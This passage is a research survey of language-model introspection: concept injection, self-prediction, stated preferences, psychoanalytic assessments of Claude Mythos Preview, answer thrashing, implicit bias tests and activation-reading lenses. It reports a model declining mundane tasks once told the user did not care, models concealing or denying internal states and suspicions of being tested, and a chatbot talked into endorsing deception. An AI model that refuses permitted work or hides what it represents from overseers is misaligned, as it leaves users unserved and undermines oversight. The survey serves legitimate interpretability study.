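Lindsey left open whether a model notices an injection and identifies its content in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Counting only coherent replies, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B noticed 54% of injections at the best layer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B noticed 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection, but neither correctly named more than 14% of the concepts at any layer.

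"Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things with no clear relation to the injected concept. If the models had partly detected the content, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Even the correct answers may not show that a model recognised what was injected. Injecting the vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", so a model that has noticed only that something is odd will sometimes name the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald also improved the model's ability to name the concept more than its ability to notice the injection, by having it say the concept's name earlier in the conversation, where it would otherwise have said "Ok". For Qwen, the largest gains were 18 percentage points for naming and 11 for noticing.

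They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. In both cases, there may be a genuine signal that something unusual has happened, followed by an invented account of what it was.

Their results also weaken the evidence that models notice injections. At many layers, a model that had received an injection was as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the layers where this happened less, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains some of the effect but apparently not all of it.

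### Noticing that something is odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a different objection, that Lindsey's results can't show whether the model is reporting "someone has changed my activations" or "something is unusual", because both statements are true in exactly the same trials.

To test whether models can distinguish injected thoughts from other unusual states, the researchers used a prompt, which they call gaslighting, that tells the model it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it. This puts the model in an unusual state through ordinary text, without directly changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injected thought by mistake in normal trials, but they often did in the gaslighting trials. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama still mostly reported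 an injected thought, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

This shows that these models don't specifically detect tampering with their activations, but neither I nor a programmer would need them to for every purpose.

A person can correctly report that he is dizzy without knowing whether he was drugged or stood up too quickly. In Lindsey's trials, the text was the same with and without an injection, so the "yes" must have come from the activations.

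Singh and colleagues reply that even this isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceeded a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the model's state, but nobody would say the rule was examining itself. To show strong introspection, researchers would need to find a separate process inside the model that represents its other states.

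Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict a label that researchers have computed from its own activations. The input's wording often revealed the label, so the model could succeed without examining its activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well as the model or better. When the team instead used labels that the words didn't reveal, based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model did little better than always giving the most common label. Nisbett and Wilson found the same weakness in people's explanations, which outsiders could match.

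### The parts that carry the report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found two stages in how an injection leads Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes". Features soon after the point of injection respond to the disturbance and suppress features in later layers, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the model, in still later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separable abilities.

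The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1, the ability first appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on the better replies alone didn't produce it.

Post-training also seems to suppress this ability, perhaps by training models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the model detected far more injections. The table compares this result with Lederman and Mahowald's. The rates for Qwen and Llama are from the layer where each model's rate was highest, and the two experiments used different concepts and injection strengths.

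| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

About 90% of the altered Gemma's claims that an injection had occurred would be true if half of the trials had injections, but only 8% would be true if 1% of conversations had them.

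A model can also deny an injection that it has detected to some degree. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model denied the injection by default, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that it had detected one. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their models said "no". In the middle layers, the injection often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000, but the last layers reversed this. A default "no" can outweigh weak evidence without any intention to deceive, so these denials aren't evidence of lying. But a model's probabilities are better evidence of what it detected than its denial is.

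Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that leaves less room for a bias towards "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in a prompt, or nowhere, and the model had to answer with the label or "none". Random guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time. Three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families found the right word in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials on average. These figures probably overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. In trials without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time.

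The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. Thirty-two "gate" heads affected whether the model reported an injection at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which word it chose. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the word from the router outputs. When they reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the injection's location.

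Zou and colleagues also count noticing an anomaly as introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the anomaly is inside the model and the report depends on it in the right way. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Both teams could accept that these models have a mechanism for reporting some internal disturbances, and that nobody has shown this mechanism to be part of a general ability to examine their own thinking.

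### Having the information and reporting it

A model's report can fail because the model lacks the information or because it can't put the information into an answer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested these two causes separately. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

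Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. So the model learned to report information that had been in its activations almost from the start.

The early model's answers often contradicted the probe because the model had not yet learned to answer correctly, not because it was lying.

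The later success is also less impressive than it sounds. The vector was four times as long as a typical token's activations, which made the change easy to detect. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe could find the altered sentence 37% of the time. The finished model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers made the change, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made it a few layers later. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to locate a disturbance like this without having much access to the rest of its computation. A programmer who wants to know why his assistant called a setting safe is asking about the rest of that computation, which contains no planted disturbance.

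### Predicting its own behaviour

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model what it would do and then check what it does. An outsider can often predict this too, so to pass the test, the model should predict its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider does. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its reply to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, though the method failed on more complex tasks.

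This is evidence that the model used something the outsider lacked. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model could have been simulating its own reply and describing the result. Similarly, a person can imagine a menu and predict that he would order the fish, without knowing why he likes fish.

Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison without specially training the models. They asked 21 open models questions about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the same models gave to those sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The models answered many of the questions correctly, but apparently without using introspection.

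The two results may differ because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour. They may also differ because the models in Song's experiment were mostly smaller.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model knows its reasons. They trained models to weigh the features of different options by randomly chosen amounts, then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The models reported the weights fairly accurately. An outsider couldn't have guessed these weights from common sense, whereas outsiders could guess people's answers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Still, the models may have learned facts about themselves in training and recalled these when asked, without observing any particular choice. A programmer could then use such reports to learn about an assistant's general habits, but not to find out why it called this setting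 safe.

### What a model says it prefers

Models' statements about what they like are harder to check, because there may be no settled preference to report. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared such statements with models' behaviour and found that agreement varied between models and conditions. Responses also changed when the set-up did, so the researchers were unsure whether they had measured anything like welfare.

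Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Eleos conducted 259 interviews and ran automated tests on two unfinished versions of the model. The model's stated preferences about tasks were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

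The consistency may come from training, since Eleos found that the model's descriptions of itself closely matched the description of Claude's nature in Anthropic's published constitution. In 83% of Anthropic's automated interviews, the model's answers included a warning that training might have made its self-reports unreliable, but that warning may also come from training.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview stood out for preferring complex tasks. This seems to conflict with Eleos's finding, but Anthropic also says it took the model's responses at face value when assessing task preferences. Both results could occur if the model says it would prefer a complex task but picks a simple one when it has to do the work.

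Eleos found one case where a model's reported reluctance matched its behaviour. One version of the model had mentioned, unprompted, that it disliked writing cheerful corporate prose. When instructed to write some, it complied without protest, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the dislike. But when Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones.

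## Reading a model as a psychoanalyst reads a patient

Psychoanalysts don't expect a patient to know why he acts as he does, so they try to infer the reasons from what he says by mistake, what he avoids and what he keeps coming back to. Language models are also poor at explaining their own behavior, which is a reason to try reading them the same way. In 2026, Anthropic published a psychiatrist's assessment of one of its models. But critics have disputed for decades whether the psychoanalysts' method works on people, and their objections apply to models too.

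### From a forgotten name to an interpretation

The analyst asks the patient to say whatever comes to mind, however embarrassing or irrelevant it seems. Freud replaced hypnosis with this method, called free association. According to the American Psychoanalytic Association's essay *Free Association in the Age of AI*, he thought resistance to it is often a sign of important unconscious material. The analyst tries to listen without looking for anything in particular. She notices slips of the tongue, gaps and repetitions, infers an idea the patient has repressed, and eventually suggests it to him.

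APsA's *Questioning Artificial Intelligence in Psychoanalysis* explains how an analyst understands slips by using Freud's best-known example, which was his own. While talking to a stranger on a journey to Herzegovina, Freud couldn't remember the name of the painter Signorelli. He could think only of Botticelli and Boltraffio, which he knew were wrong. "Signor" is "Herr" in German, which reminded him of Herzegovina and of a story about sex and death there that he had just decided not to tell. "Boltraffio" reminded him of Trafoi, the village where he had heard that one of his patients had killed himself. He concluded that he had forgotten the painter's name because he had been pushing these subjects out of his mind.

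### Why the patient's agreement proves little

An analyst can't look inside a patient to check an interpretation, so she judges it by whether he accepts it, remembers something that fits, or gets better. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that all of these could result from suggestion. A patient who respects his analyst and wants to please her may pick up what she expects and supply it, including memories that fit.

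Freud knew this objection. Grünbaum reconstructs his best answer as follows:

1. A patient recovers lastingly from a neurosis only if he gains a correct insight into its unconscious causes.
2. Only psychoanalysis can give him that insight.
3. Patients in psychoanalysis do recover lastingly.
4. The interpretations they accepted were therefore largely correct.

If the premises were true, suggestion would do little harm, because a false interpretation wouldn't cure anyone. But some neurotic patients recover without treatment, and others through therapies that don't look for unconscious causes. So a patient's recovery can't show that an interpretation was right.

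Grünbaum also argued that free association could not identify causes, even if the analyst had no influence on it. Freud may well have been thinking about death that day, and his associations may have led back to it, but he could still have forgotten the painter's name for some other reason.

Defenders of psychoanalysis have answered both points. Freud wrote in 1937 that a patient's "yes" is worth little, and that he trusted new memories more. But new memories are better evidence only if the analyst didn't prompt them. Philosophers such as Jim Hopkins reply that every day, without experiments, we explain each other's actions by finding a motive that fits, and that psychoanalysis extends this practice. This is reasonable when the motive fits closely and there are few other explanations, but it is harder to apply to slips, which have many.

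### Slips without a secret

In *The Freudian Slip* (1974), Sebastiano Timpanaro, an Italian classical scholar who knew a great deal about copyists' mistakes, examined the case of a young man who quoted a line of Virgil to Freud and left out *aliquis*, "someone". The man's associations led through liquids and a saint's blood to his fear that a woman he knew had missed her period. Timpanaro pointed out that *aliquis* is the word a German speaker would most easily drop, because it fits awkwardly into the grammar of the line and the line makes sense without it. He also showed that the other words in the line could have led to the same worry. Similarly, the name Signorelli may just have been replaced by that of a more famous painter with the same ending.

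Freud replied to explanations of this kind that similar sounds make a slip easier but don't cause it, just as a dark and lonely street doesn't cause a robbery. The comparison assumes that the slip has some other cause, as the robbery has a robber, and Timpanaro doubted this.

In the 1970s the psychologists Michael Motley and Bernard Baars produced slips of the tongue in the laboratory. People silently read several word pairs that followed one pattern of initial sounds, then had to say aloud a pair that reversed it. "Darn bore" might then come out as "barn door". Such a slip doesn't require a hidden motive, but what people had on their minds affected the slips they made. Men who expected an electric shock were more likely to turn "shad bock" into "bad shock", and men tested by a provocatively dressed woman made more sexual slips.

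This supports Freud somewhat, since it shows that a thought unrelated to the task can influence a slip. But the men knew they might get a shock. In a later experiment, some word pairs would have become obscene if misspoken. People made fewer slips on these pairs but sweated more, even when they said the words correctly, as though they had formed the obscene phrase and stopped it in time. This is fairly good evidence of an internal censor, but not of one that hides things from the speaker.

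Researchers can test a model for suggestion by offering an interpretation to only one of two copies. They can also alter the supposed cause of a slip and see whether the slip goes away. Freud couldn't do this with the thoughts about death that he blamed for his own slip.

### How the therapist's manner changes the answers

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. They asked the models open questions about their past, then gave them questionnaires designed for people. The models described pretraining as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment, and replacement by a newer model as a constant threat. No prompt had supplied these stories, though the therapist made encouraging remarks such as "I totally understand you".

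The results depended heavily on the therapist's manner. On a standard anxiety questionnaire, the models' answers reached the range for moderate or severe anxiety in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of those with a cognitive therapist, but never with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries. One version of ChatGPT also scored 12 out of 21 when it got the questions one at a time and 0 when it got them all at once. When ChatGPT saw the complete questionnaire, it often recognised it and gave healthy answers. The scores seem to depend on how the interview was conducted at least as much as on the model.

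The themes of the stories were more stable. They hardly changed when the researchers removed the earlier conversation, and direct contradiction didn't detectably suppress them. When the researchers banned words about training, the models expressed related ideas in other words. The same themes appeared in a performance review, which involved no therapist.

So the therapist's suggestions can't account for everything, but the themes don't require a repressed trauma either. Models are trained on a great deal of text about how companies train, test and replace them, and they have few other events to report when someone asks for their life story. Khadangi and colleagues describe the pattern as a feature of the models' output and make no claim about suffering or any particular internal representation.

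They also tried the procedure on Claude, which repeatedly declined to be the client and directed the concern back to the human user.

### Twenty hours with Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside psychiatrist to assess Claude Mythos Preview. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts. He or she spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in half-hour sessions several times a week. Each block of four to six hours took place in one continuous conversation, so the model could refer back to earlier sessions in that block.

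The psychiatrist found three main concerns: loneliness and a lack of continuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The model's main emotional states appeared to be curiosity and anxiety. The psychiatrist also found excessive worry, self-monitoring and compulsive compliance, but good reality testing and no sign of psychosis. Overall, the psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". The model's usual defences were compliance and intellectualisation (thinking at length about something to avoid an uncomfortable feeling about it).

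The psychiatrist also described Mythos Preview as "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word". He or she treated this as a fact about how the model relates to people, but Grünbaum would expect suggestion to distort the findings most in such a patient. It is somewhat reassuring that Eleos found Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on questions about its own welfare. A better test would have several clinicians with different theories interview separate copies of the model without knowing one another's findings. If only the psychodynamic clinicians found a fear of dependence, the finding would probably have come from them rather than from the model.

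Training also complicates this kind of reading. Mythos Preview often says things like "I genuinely don't know what I am". When Anthropic traced such statements to the training data that had most influenced them, it often found material written to shape Claude's character, especially about uncertainty over its consciousness. A psychiatrist who finds that Claude is uncertain about its identity may therefore be finding an uncertainty that Anthropic trained into it. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a later Claude model answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them.

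A trait that comes from training can still be real. People also get much of their character from others, and a compulsion to be useful matters to users wherever it came from. The psychiatrist's description should be judged by whether it predicts anything outside the sessions. For example, it predicts that the model will have distress caused by a fear of failure, and will probably suppress it to perform.

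Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview needed a tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned nothing. The model tried 847 times to get round the problem, and activations associated with the concept "desperate" gradually rose over these attempts. It also wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Its words matched its activations in this case, though one example can't refute the prediction.

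### Scoring defences

The psychiatrist also wrote a test that doesn't depend on long sessions. Of its 475 prompts, 400 are emotionally charged and meant to provoke one of eight defences, such as denial, projection or rationalisation. The other 75 are controls with no likely conflict. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies using a clinical coding guide.

| Model | Replies scored as defensive |
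|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4% |
| Opus 4.1 | 11% |
| Opus 4 | 15% |

If these are percentages of the 400 charged prompts, Opus 4 gave about 60 defensive replies, Opus 4.6 about 16 and Mythos Preview about 8. The drop from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview is too large to be chance, though Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may differ only by chance.

It is harder to know what improved, because the judge may miss a defence that it shares with the models it scored. They come from the same company and have had similar training. The judge may be particularly likely to miss intellectualisation, even though it detected that defence most often, because an intellectualising reply can look like a thoughtful answer. Human clinicians could score a sample of the replies to show how serious the problem is.

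The score could also be low simply because Anthropic got better at training models to sound open and calm. If an analyst treated that calm as a defence, no reply could count against the diagnosis, and the test would be pointless.

Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for real behaviour are hard to predict. The limitations it lists are that conversations are restricted in length, the model has no memory between them, and it has no biography in the usual sense. The lack of a biography is a serious limitation for psychoanalysis, which uses a patient's past to explain present conflicts.

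### A model that kept writing 48

The closest thing to a Freudian slip in a language model is probably what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, the model calculates that a triangle's area is 24 cm² but writes 48. It notices the mistake, corrects it and writes 48 again. After several more attempts, it writes "I think a demon has possessed me" and finally submits 48.

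An analyst might have asked the model what 48 reminded it of. Anthropic instead checked the training data and found that the problem was labeled with the wrong answer, 48, so training had rewarded the model for giving it. The researchers also traced the answer back through the activations to a feature that promotes "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem, before it had calculated anything.

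Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. It also occurred where no answer was wrongly labelled, for example with variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that memorised text sequences can cause it more generally. Someone who has moved house may write their old address on a form, cross it out and write the old address again for much the same reason. This explanation is close to Timpanaro's view of slips, in which a familiar phrase displaces the right one.

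The model's emotional language has a counterpart in its activations, which Anthropic averaged over 40 cases of thrashing. Activations for concepts such as "stubborn" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Activations for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. This shows that the model represented these emotions, but not that it felt them.

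If a painful conflict had produced the slip, one might expect signs of it beforehand. In these averages, the change comes with the first error, so it looks like a reaction to the mistake. This timing isn't conclusive evidence, because an average can hide earlier signs in a few cases, and a repressed wish might not involve any of the emotions that Anthropic measured.

These cases don't seem to require a repressed wish as an explanation. The cause of the repeated 48s is unconscious in the sense that the model can't identify it. But repression is supposed to keep an idea out of a patient's words, and this model can't stop writing 48 and produces long complaints about it.

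### Word association again

Researchers have also revived word association as a test of prejudice. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that GPT-4 showed hardly any bias on standard tests. When a question didn't give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, the model said so 98% of the time rather than falling back on a stereotype.

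They then gave models a shuffled list of words, half associated with one group and half with another, and told them to write one of two names or labels after each word. For example, the labels might be "boy" and "girl" and the words school subjects. The score is then the share of science subjects that the model pairs with "boy", plus the share of humanities subjects that it pairs with "girl", minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. In one typical reply, GPT-4 followed the stereotype for five of the seven subjects in each group, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. On a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 scored 1 because it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

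Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. A later study, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), found the same split in seven models, which showed no bias against transgender people when asked directly but in most cases paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones.

These associations don't necessarily mean that the models hold a prejudice they deny. The instructions require the model to choose a label for every word, and a stereotype may be the only thing that makes one choice more natural than the other. People who reject a stereotype still know what it is. Bai and colleagues' tests of decisions are therefore more worrying. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and then recommended which of two jobs each should apply for. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial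 job and the White candidate for the executive one. These biases were weaker than the associations, and the models are old, but such a bias could harm someone.

Letting a model reason before it answers can lower its bias score on the association test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test with the 15 stereotypes on which earlier work had found consistent bias. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though the two models may also differ in other ways. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

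To test whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general, Apsel and Jones used words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations. GPT and Claude models probably use reasoning to recognise a social stereotype and apply what they learned about it in post-training.

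A Freudian could reasonably call that a censor, but the experiment measured only replies, so it can't show whether the association stayed active inside the model after it disappeared from the answers. Apsel and Jones also favour a view of human bias that has little to do with repression. On this view, people associate two things because they have often encountered them together, and an association test picks up those regularities whatever the person believes.

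### The automated subject and the algorithmic unconscious

*Structured Like a Language Model* (Magee, Arora and Munn, 2022) applies psychoanalytic theory to language models more broadly, describing OpenAI's InstructGPT as an "automated subject". It compares what InstructGPT learned in pretraining to Freud's id, a mass of competing desires taken from the internet. In this comparison, post-training acts as a superego that represses some of those desires, and the ego has to decide how to answer the user.

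Magee and colleagues interviewed three chatbots based on the model. One of them, Ali, had instructions to be truthful and insisted that no situation could justify deception. After a series of leading questions, it agreed that a chatbot might lie for the greater good. They compare this to transference, in which a patient redirects feelings about an important person in his life towards the analyst. On their reading, Ali moved its commitment from its instructions to the interviewer.

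A tendency to agree with the user explains the same exchange with fewer assumptions. Magee and colleagues noticed that beginning a question with "and" seemed to make the chatbots more likely to go along with it. They also acknowledge that the model has no body or biography and, ultimately, no desire. Their comparison is still a useful reminder that post-training can change what a model says without removing what it learned before.

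In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Boisnard (2026) uses "unconscious" in a more technical sense, to mean processes within the model that neither the model nor its users can examine. The philosopher Luca Possati also uses the term "algorithmic unconscious", but Boisnard says that Possati mainly studies how people project their own unconscious onto machines. One of Boisnard's examples is how a model divides text into tokens. In his comparison, Arabic sentences needed between 1.6 and almost 4 times as many tokens as the same sentences in English, depending on the system. Arabic speakers therefore pay more and can fit less text into a conversation.

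This is a measurable disadvantage, and users rarely know about it. But if every hidden mechanism counts as unconscious, so does a thermostat's wiring. Boisnard comes closer to Freud when he describes safety training as an "algorithmic superego", because that training stops a model from saying certain things.

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan held that the unconscious is structured like a language, so his followers have an obvious interest in systems made of language. The Slovenian philosopher Alenka Zupančič describes ChatGPT as a vast network of "free" associations that react to the words in a user's question. In her view, it lacks a relation to someone else whose wishes puzzle it. On Lacan's theory, a person becomes a subject by wondering what others really want from him. Geal (2025), in *A large language model is structured like the unconscious*, thinks that models show an unconscious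 can exist without a conscious human agent. He compares their failure to recognise gaps in their own processing to psychosis.

Post-training rewards a model for guessing what its judges want, and the psychiatrist found Claude almost too attentive to cues about what people want. So in one sense Zupančič is wrong to doubt that ChatGPT wonders what we want beyond what we say. She could reply that predicting a preference is different from being troubled by it. To assess that reply, we would need to know what being troubled would look like in a model, and her essay offers no test for it.

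APsA's two essays also deny that models have an unconscious. The one on free association relies partly on Claude's statement that human associations come from the unconscious, while its own replies come from predicting tokens. That may be true, but Claude could have learned to say it from other people's writing, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside Claude.

Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, object to the idea of an automated subject. Psychoanalysis is a theory of how human beings come to be who they are through the language and society they are born into, their early relationships, and trauma and repression. None of this applies to a chatbot. They would rather use the theory to study chatbot users, who treat ChatGPT as an all-knowing authority and are then disappointed when it makes things up.

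Their objection is convincing against applying psychoanalytic theory as a whole, since calling a model's pretraining a childhood teaches us nothing about the model. It is less convincing against borrowing a single idea that still makes sense without the rest of the theory.

### What repression in a model would have to be

The concept of repression might still apply to a language model if the part about childhood is left out. Repression would then mean that a representation is active in the model and affects what it does, but an identifiable process keeps it out of the model's words. If researchers switched that process off, the model would report the representation.

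The last part matters because most of what a model computes never appears in its words. Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it did addition, but apparently nothing was holding back the correct description. Repression also has to differ from lying, as the hysteric in Freud's lecture differs from the criminal. If a model gives the true answer once it has no reason to hide it, it was keeping a secret, as the criminal does.

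The table compares the cases that come closest.

| Case | Active inside the model | Affects what it does | A known process keeps it out of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer thrashing | Yes, researchers found a feature promoting "48" | Yes | No, the model writes it repeatedly |
| Stereotyped associations | Not measured in the association tests | Yes, in word pairs and some recommendations | Perhaps, when some models reason first |
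| A hint that the model uses but doesn't mention | Inferred from the changed answer | Yes | Not identified |
| An injected thought that the model denies | Yes, researchers put it there | Not shown beyond the model's answers about it | Yes, at least in part |

The last case offers the best evidence of a process that blocks a report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B, the model reported far more injected concepts, so something linked to refusal had apparently been suppressing those reports. But this process seems to make the model less likely to claim unusual thoughts in general, rather than blocking a particular idea. The researchers also supplied the concepts, which had no known role in the model's other behaviour.

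Researchers have therefore found each part of repression in at least one case, but not all of them in the same case. Freud's theory also requires a motive, since patients repress what is painful to them. The closest equivalent in a model would be training that penalises the model for mentioning something without removing that thing's influence on it. Developers could do this by accident if they penalised admissions in the model's reasoning.

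Researchers could also create such a case deliberately, as an experiment. They would train a model to rely on a planted hint, penalise every mention of it, and check that the hint was still active and still changed the answers. Then they would ask about the hint in a setting where the model had learned that admissions carry no penalty. If the model admitted using the hint, it had been concealing that use. If it still denied using the hint, and could report it only after researchers had disabled whatever was blocking the report, "repression" would be a fair description.

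## Translating activations into words

To show that a model was repressing an idea, researchers would have to find the idea in its activations while it wrote about something else. A probe can do this only for an idea that someone has thought to look for. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that avoid this limit by translating activations into words. One produces a ranked list of single words, and the other writes a short description. Researchers have used both to find things that a model represented but didn't mention, such as a suspicion that it was being tested. But the translations can be wrong, much as an analyst's account of a patient can.

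### Words that a model is disposed to say

In David Bau's *gato* example, researchers found "cat" by applying the model's output step directly to activations from its middle layers. This skips the later layers, which would have changed the activations, so it works badly early in the model. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the skipped layers.

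Slightly changing one number in a middle layer also changes some numbers in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for each pair of a middle-layer number and a last-layer number. Anthropic's researchers calculated it at many positions in a thousand texts and averaged the results to get one table, *J*, for each layer. In a single text, an activation might lead to the word "Paris" only because the text is a quiz about capitals. Averaging removes most such effects and keeps what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

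To read a set of activations *h*, the researchers calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J* *h*))

Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates what *h* will contribute to the last layer. The norm step rescales the result to a standard size, as the model does before producing its own output. The model's matrix *W*_U then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

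In a toy example with two activations, let *h* be (2, 1) and let the rows of *J* be (0.5, 0) and (1, −1). Then *J* *h* is (1, 1), which already has the standard size. Suppose the rows of *W*_U are (1, 1) for "halfway", (1, −1) for "five" and (−1, 0) for "bread". The scores are then 2, 0 and −1, and the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. "Halfway" gets the largest share, even if the next word the model writes is "three".

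In a similar case, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the top words in its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the list switched to the token the model was about to write. "Halfway" is good evidence that the model was tracking its progress. "Consciousness" is weaker evidence that it was introspecting, because it might represent that word merely from understanding the instruction.

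### Reporting a thought, controlling it and using it

The lens has a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers define the "J-space" as the activations they can build by adding up a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and the lens can read almost nothing in the first third of the layers.

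In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This was expected, since the lens is designed to find activations that affect the model's words, but other activations might have had the same effect. To test this, the researchers made vectors for whole concepts, as in concept injection, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

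Models also have some control over these representations. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The Golden Gate Bridge still appeared when the model was told not to think about it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials with such instructions. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure, but they haven't ruled out that the instruction alone produced the word.

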